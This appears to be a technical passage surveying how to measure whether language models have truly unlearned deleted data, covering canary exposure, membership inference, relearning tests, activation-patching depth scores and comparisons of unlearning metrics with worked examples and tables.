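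References that seem suitable can still lead to wrong results. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, tested this by applying a membership test to models they had retrained without the deleted records, where a fair test should give an AUC of about 0.5. They fine-tuned two small language models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, on scientific abstracts or passages from books. Their score was already calibrated, because it divided each record's loss by its loss before fine-tuning.

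| Records and comparison set | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Abstracts, benchmark's "unseen" records | 0.474 | 0.473 |
| Book passages, benchmark's "unseen" records | 0.122 | 0.257 |
| Book passages, unused records from the same pool | not tested | 0.523 |

With the benchmark's own comparison set, the deleted book passages were far more predictable to the retrained models than the "unseen" ones were. The benchmark separates books by whether they were probably in the models' original training data, not by whether their passages were in the fine-tuning data. As in Gu and colleagues' comparison with court documents, fine-tuning on the retained passages probably made the deleted ones more predictable too, because both came from the same pool.

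Replacing the comparison set with unused passages from the same pool brought the AUC for Qwen close to 0.5. Gulati and Wunder ran this check only after seeing the first result and for only one model. The AUC was about 0.46 before fine-tuning, so scoring both groups at that point would not have revealed the problem.

A developer who expects deletion requests can therefore set aside a random sample of documents from each source before training and use them as references. The match will be less exact if the people who request deletion write differently from everyone else. The developer can use a few retraining runs to check whether the references are fair for a given kind of data, without repeating the runs for every request.

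## What a low exposure leaves unproved, and which other measures to add

Even when the exposure of every canary has returned to chance level, a model can still output the same secrets under another prompt or after a little more training. The canaries may also be easier or harder to remove than the data people care about, and no single measure tests for all of these problems.

### Other wordings and other contexts

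An exposure test scores a secret in one fixed context. Gradient ascent on the sentence "The random number is 281265017" makes those digits less likely after "The random number is". It doesn't necessarily make them less likely after "Her account number is", or make the same number less likely when it is written out in words.

Evidence of this problem comes from question answering. In *OpenUnlearning*, a framework for comparing unlearning methods and metrics, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) cite earlier work in which paraphrasing the input raised an unlearned model's scores as much as tenfold. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) points out that the model may also paraphrase its answer, leaking the forgotten information while scoring low on word overlap. Garbled text also scores low, although it is not successful unlearning. The paper therefore uses another language model to rate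 each answer's fluency and its distance in meaning from the forgotten answer.

A tester with random canaries can repeat the exposure test in several contexts, such as a paraphrased opening, a direct question, and no opening at all. The chance distribution of exposure is the same in every context because the canary's value is random. A context is informative only if the canaries had high exposure there before unlearning. Testing more contexts increases the probability of a high exposure by chance, so if a single canary is tested in ten contexts, the result is significant at the 5% level only if its exposure reaches about 7.6 in at least one of them.

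### The audit of a reasoning model

The context can include text that the model has just written, such as its reasoning. *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries* found that unlearning removed canaries from a model's answers more than from its reasoning. It also tested how much the answers depended on that reasoning.

Each canary was a distinctive phrase about one of 60 invented authors, and the prompt supplied its first six words. The researchers used two measures. Exact reproduction is the share of canaries that appear in full in the answer. The per-token match gives the model all the correct earlier tokens and checks whether its most likely next token is the right one. They also replaced the model's reasoning with a short neutral sentence or with nothing, and repeated the whole experiment with a different random seed:

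| Reasoning before the answer | Exact reproduction, first run | Per-token match, first run | Exact reproduction, second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own | 0.60 | not reported | 0.68 |
| Short neutral sentence | 0.37 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| None | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Before unlearning, exact reproduction with the model's own reasoning was 1.00. In the first run it fell to 0.60, while the per-token match stayed at 0.90 or more. Removing the reasoning lowered exact reproduction further in the first run, but in the second it led the model to reproduce nearly every canary. A tester who used only the model's normal answers in the second run would have counted about a third of the canaries as forgotten, although the model could still complete all of them.

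The two measures can differ this much because they treat an early stop differently. In 12 of the 14 cases where the reasoning contained the canary but the answer did not, the answer repeated the six supplied words and ended there. Exact reproduction counts that as a complete failure. The per-token test would count only one token as wrong, because it supplies the correct token and continues to the next one.

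The researchers do not treat the high per-token match as evidence of whether the weights still hold the canaries. Part of the match may come from words that any model would guess from the six supplied words and the correct tokens that follow. They did not test openings paired with the wrong continuation, or phrases about other authors, so they have no baseline. A score of 0.96 would be strong evidence of memory if phrases the model had never seen scored 0.3, but weak evidence if they scored 0.9. In an exposure test, the references provide this baseline.

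The gap between reasoning and answers also calls for caution. On a second model, based on Llama, the gap was −0.92, but only because the model often left out the marker that ends its reasoning, so the software counted everything as the answer. Counting the same text as reasoning would have given +0.92. An exposure test that scores reasoning and answers separately therefore needs a check that the text has been split in the right place.

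### Information that remains in the weights

Exposure depends on the model's output probabilities, which a small change in the weights can alter greatly. Several recent papers therefore test unlearned models by relearning, which means training them briefly and checking whether the forgotten material returns.

Unlearned models often recover what they had forgotten when they are trained on it again or on related material. According to *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), models unlearned by gradient ascent, by NPO, or by training them to answer "I don't know" quickly recovered the forgotten facts when trained on them again. The paper's own method resisted better, but not as well as retraining a model without those facts. *BLADE* (2026) reports that one pass of training on the forget set also weakened the effect of two newer methods. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) studied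 removing a capability rather than particular texts. After gradient ascent, one model regained most of its lost test score within 25 training steps on new examples from the same subject.

Relearning on the forget set is difficult to interpret, because it would teach the facts to any model. The tester needs to train the retrained model in the same way and compare the gains. Dorna and colleagues use the ratio

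gain in the retrained model / gain in the unlearned model

with a maximum of 1. If the same training raises a score by 0.2 in the retrained model and by 0.5 in the unlearned one, the ratio is 0.4, which suggests that the unlearned model was recovering something it still held.

Training the unlearned model on text outside the removal request avoids part of this difficulty. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) did this and found that text with the same sentence structure but different names brought forgotten answers back, while text about the same people in a different format did not.

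This test is especially clear with random canaries. A tester who has unlearned 100 canaries that share a format can briefly train the unlearned model on a random 50 of them, then measure the exposure of the other 50. Learning one random number gives no information about another, so if the model had forgotten the canaries, the mean exposure of the other 50 would stay at about 1.44, with a standard error of 0.20. A rise to 4 would show that the information was still in the weights. No rise would be weaker evidence that the information was gone, since different training might still recover it.

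The tester can also look inside the model. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, compare hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer of a model passes to the next. Their unlearning depth score uses the original, retrained and unlearned models:

1. Run the original model on a text that contains the secret. At one layer, replace its hidden states at the positions that predict the secret with those of the retrained model, and record how far the secret's average log-probability falls. Call this fall D1.
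2. Do the same with the hidden states of the unlearned model, and call the fall D2.
3. Divide D2 by D1, and limit the result to between 0 and 1.
4. Average the ratios over the layers where D1 is above 0.05, giving more weight to layers with a larger D1.

A score of 0 means that the original model can still decode the secret from the unlearned model's hidden states, and 1 means that it can do so no better than from the retrained model's. In one example, with the secret phrase "historical fiction", D1 was 1.299 and D2 was 0.299 at layer 13, a ratio of 0.23, and the score over all layers was 0.21. A simpler method, which converts each layer's hidden states directly into word predictions, gave a score of 0.80. From that score, the phrase would have seemed mostly gone, but the unlearning method had changed how the model represented the phrase without removing it.

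A method that scores well on the model's outputs may not score well on its internals, and vice versa. The researchers also rated each method by how closely its membership inference results matched those of a retrained model, with 1 as a perfect match. NPO scored 0.88 on this scale but only 0.62 for depth, while UNDIAL scored 0.09 and 0.87 respectively.

The depth score cannot detect over-forgetting, because a model that has forgotten more than the retrained one still scores 1. Lee, Kim and Jo tested it only on short facts in TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. Without a retrained model, the second step alone still ranks unlearned models in almost the same order as the full score, but the result no longer has a fixed scale.

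### Unequal risk across examples

Most tests of unlearning use a randomly chosen forget set, so their results describe the average example. *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this hides a greater risk for people whose data is unusual.

They used telephone area codes in the Enron emails as one example. The Houston code, 713, appears 135,307 times in the dataset, and 484, for Allentown in Pennsylvania, appears once. A random sample of emails will therefore contain almost no rare codes. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on 10,000 emails and compared three forget sets of 100:

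- emails chosen at random,
- the same emails with each area code changed to the rarest one, and
- real emails with the rarest area codes.

They call the second set canaries, although its area code is fixed, not random. Nothing else in those emails changed, so any difference from the first set must come from the area code.

As in the MUSE benchmark, they scored each set by the percentage difference between a membership inference attack's AUC on the unlearned model and on the retrained one, but here a positive number means incomplete forgetting. These are some of the results for an attack based on loss:

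| Method | Random emails | Same emails, rare code | Real emails with rare codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 19.0% | 28.3% | 34.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 8.9% | 14.0% | 12.7% |
| Retraining only the last layers | 2.7% | 8.0% | 12.4% |
| SCRUB | 16.7% | 25.1% | 32.1% |

SCRUB pushes the model's predictions on the forget set away from the original model's and keeps its predictions on other data close to the original's. Leakage was at least 20% higher for the rarer data in most cases across all the methods, attacks and datasets.

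Much of this difference was present before unlearning, because the model had memorised the rare codes more strongly. Gradient ascent was about equally effective on both kinds of email, removing 53% of the leakage for random emails and 51% for the altered ones. Retraining the last layers removed 86% for random emails but only 64% for real emails with rare codes, so the rare data was also harder to remove with that method.

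The pattern did not always hold. In Llama-2 7B, gradient ascent over-forgot all three sets, and the random emails most, at −56.2% compared with −43.0% for the altered ones. Wei and colleagues recommend testing all three sets and reporting the result furthest from zero.

A canary with random digits will usually have a rare area code, since a common one such as 713 comes up only once in a thousand draws. In this respect, random canaries are closer to the high-risk cases than to the average. But they differ from ordinary sentences in how hard they are to remove and how much damage removal does, as in the translation experiment by Baluta and colleagues. A test should therefore include real examples of the kind people may ask to have removed, with the rarest in a separate group.

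### Four other measures on one short sequence

Real examples rarely have a known randomness space, so testers often use measures that do not need one. The following example uses a sequence of seven tokens, "The code is 4 7 1 9". Suppose that after unlearning, the model gives these probabilities:

| Token | Probability, given the correct tokens before it | Bits | Model's most likely token? |
|---|---|---|---|
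| code | 1/64 | 6 | no |
| is | 1/2 | 1 | yes |
| 4 | 1/8 | 3 | no (it prefers 2) |
| 7 | 1/2 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | yes |
| 9 | 1/2 | 1 | yes |

**Exact reproduction** is the share of attempts in which the model's continuation equals the true one. With N openings and K continuations of each,

exact reproduction = number of exact continuations / (N × K)

Whether the model reproduces the sequence depends on how much of it the tester supplies. If the model always picks its most likely token, it fails after "The code is", because it writes 2 first, but succeeds after "The code is 4".

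**Extraction likelihood** averages over openings of different lengths. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, introduced it along with gradient ascent for language models. For a sequence of T tokens,

EL_n = average, over openings of 1 to T − n tokens, of the share of n-token runs in the model's continuation that also occur in the true continuation

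They use runs of ten tokens, but the example needs shorter ones. With runs of two tokens (n = 2), there are five openings. Suppose the model's continuations of "The", "The code" and "The code is" share no pair of consecutive tokens with the true text. Suppose also that it continues "The code is 4" with "7 1 9" and "The code is 4 7" with "1 9", so every pair in those two continuations matches. EL_2 is then (0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 1)/5, or 0.40.

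**Memorisation accuracy** is the share of tokens after the first that the model ranks as most likely when it has all the correct tokens before them:

MA = number of correct first choices / (T − 1)

Here it is 4/6, or 0.67. This is the same kind of per-token match as in the audit of the reasoning model.

**Membership inference scores** are based on the loss. The six tokens have a total loss of 13 bits, an average of 2.2 each. One variant, Min-K%, averages the loss over only the least likely tokens. Here the least likely third are "code" and "4", which average 4.5 bits. Another variant divides the loss by the size of the text after ordinary file compression, to correct for text that is simple anyway. These scores mean little alone, so the tester compares them with the scores of unseen texts.

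Exposure is calculated from the four digits alone. Their total loss is 6 bits, so the model gives the code a probability of 1/64 after "The code is". At most 64 codes can be that likely, because probabilities sum to 1. The true code therefore ranks 64th or better out of 10,000, and its exposure is at least 7.3 bits.

### What each measure can detect

In this example, the rate of exact reproduction from the natural opening is zero, but someone who could check guesses would find the code within 64 tries. Exposure detects this remaining memory, and the tester can calculate its chance level, but it does not show what the model will write. A successful reproduction directly proves that a secret can leak, while even the highest possible exposure does not.

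A test for exact reproduction can also miss partial leaks in longer texts. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Free Privacy-Preserving for LLMs via Model Inversion and Selective Unlearning*, added 500 texts containing invented personal details to the training data of several models. In the largest model (1.4 billion parameters), unlearning reduced exact reproduction from 21.4% to zero, but the model still produced at least one of the personal details for 3% of the texts.

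Extraction likelihood detects some of these partial leaks and works on any sufficiently long text. But it uses only the tokens the model generates, so it cannot distinguish a secret ranked second from one ranked last. Memorisation accuracy responds to single tokens but needs a baseline, because a model correctly predicts many words of ordinary text that it wasn't trained on.

Jang and colleagues take that baseline from text outside the training data. They count a sequence as forgotten when its extraction likelihood and memorisation accuracy are both no higher than the averages for that text. This criterion usefully limits how much memorisation can remain, but it sets no lower limit on either measure. It also applies the same thresholds to every text. A retrained model may predict a standard software licence much better than the average text, so lowering the licence's scores to the average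 would be over-forgetting.

The rule also needs a separate check on the rest of the model, as results from Cha, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*, show. They used it to decide when to stop unlearning 32 passages, each 200 tokens long. With gradient ascent, the averages over five sets of passages were:

| Model | Extraction likelihood (n = 10) | Memorisation accuracy | Perplexity on general text |
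|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 125M, before | 30.9% | 77.4% | 17.8 |
| GPT-Neo 125M, after | 1.0% | 27.4% | 577.8 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B, before | 67.6% | 92.2% | 11.5 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B, after | 1.9% | 30.4% | 15.8 |

The two models look about equally successful by the forgetting measures, but unlearning ruined the smaller one.

Membership inference can detect errors in both directions if the tester compares the result with a retrained model. It also suits groups of real records, for which nobody can list the alternatives. It is less precise for a single secret because it usually scores the whole text. In the worked example, the non-secret word "code" accounts for 6 of the 13 bits. An exposure test removes this noise by comparing different codes in an otherwise identical sentence.

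### Comparisons of unlearning metrics

Dorna and colleagues compared twelve metrics on a Llama model with a billion parameters and questions from TOFU. They trained 30 models with the information to be forgotten and 30 without it. Faithfulness is the probability that a metric gives a higher score to a random model from the first group than to one from the second. They then took unlearned models that had passed each metric and tested whether the metric's result still held after relearning on the forget set and after rounding the weights to 4 bits.

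Lee, Kim and Jo repeated the comparison in 2026 with 20 metrics and 150 unlearned models. They changed the formulas for robustness so that a metric also loses points if its score drops for reasons unrelated to memory, such as poorer writing. All values run from 0 to 1, and higher is better:

| Metric | Faithfulness, 2025 | Faithfulness, 2026 | Stability under relearning, 2025 | Stability under relearning, 2026 |
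|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Membership inference by loss | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Word overlap (ROUGE) | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Unlearning depth score | – | 0.97 | – | 0.90 |

Extraction strength depends on how much of a text the tester must supply before the model completes the rest exactly. Exact memorisation is essentially the same measure as memorisation accuracy. The truth ratio compares the probability of a correct answer with the probabilities of false ones.

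In both studies, extraction strength had the best overall result among the output-based metrics. The truth ratio and membership inference distinguished the two groups of models well, but their results often changed after relearning. The stability values from the two years are only roughly comparable because the formulas differ.

Neither study included exposure. Of the metrics they tested, the truth ratio is the most similar to it, since both compare a true value with alternatives. Exposure may therefore be good at detecting whether a model has the information, but it also uses output probabilities, so there is little reason to expect its results to hold any better after relearning.

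The ranking of metrics also depends on the kind of model. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) compared 13 metrics on a model that processes images and text. BLEU and ROUGE-L, which measure word overlap, ranked first and second overall, although ROUGE had done poorly in the text-only studies.

A reliable metric can still mislead a tester who assumes that less measured knowledge is always better. To rank unlearning methods, Dorna and colleagues combined their best metrics into a forgetting score, on which 1 means the least remaining knowledge. The retrained model scored 0.31. Gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set scored 0.97, but only 0.003 for privacy because its behaviour was so far from that of the retrained model.

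### Choosing a measure

| Purpose | Measure | What else the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether a planted secret is back at chance level | Exposure, in both directions | Matched references and more than one context |
| Prove that a secret can still leak | Exact reproduction | Several openings and many attempts |
| Find partial recall of long passages | Extraction likelihood and memorisation accuracy | Scores for the same passages in a retrained model |
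| Check a group of real records | Membership inference | Unseen records from the same source, and a separate result for rare cases |
| Check a single ordinary sentence | Generalised exposure | A retrained model |
| Find out whether forgotten material can return | Exposure after relearning | Canaries left out of the relearning, or a retrained model trained in the same way |
| Look for information inside the model | Unlearning depth score | The original and retrained models, and a test for over-forgetting |
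| Find out whether an attacker can tell what was removed | Attacks based on gradients | Access to the weights |

The tester should apply each measure both before and after unlearning, because a low value may only mean that the model copied the secret from its input and never memorised it.

### Other meanings of "exposure"

Some papers use the word for quantities that have nothing to do with rank. The "sample-level exposure rate" of Zhou and colleagues is the share of texts for which at least one sensitive detail appears in at least one of the model's continuations:

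exposure rate = texts with at least one leaked detail / all texts

The largest model's exposure rate fell from 32.2% to 3.0% after unlearning. An exposure rate of 0% is desirable because it means that no detail appeared in any attempt, whereas exposures of 0 bits suggest over-forgetting. A secret could also have an exposure of 20 bits but never appear in the generated text, in which case it would not raise the exposure rate.

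The same paper uses "exposure levels" to mean the number of times each text appears in the training data, which ranges from 10 to 100. Before comparing values from two papers, a reader should check whether "exposure" means a rank in bits, a percentage of leaked texts or a number of repetitions.
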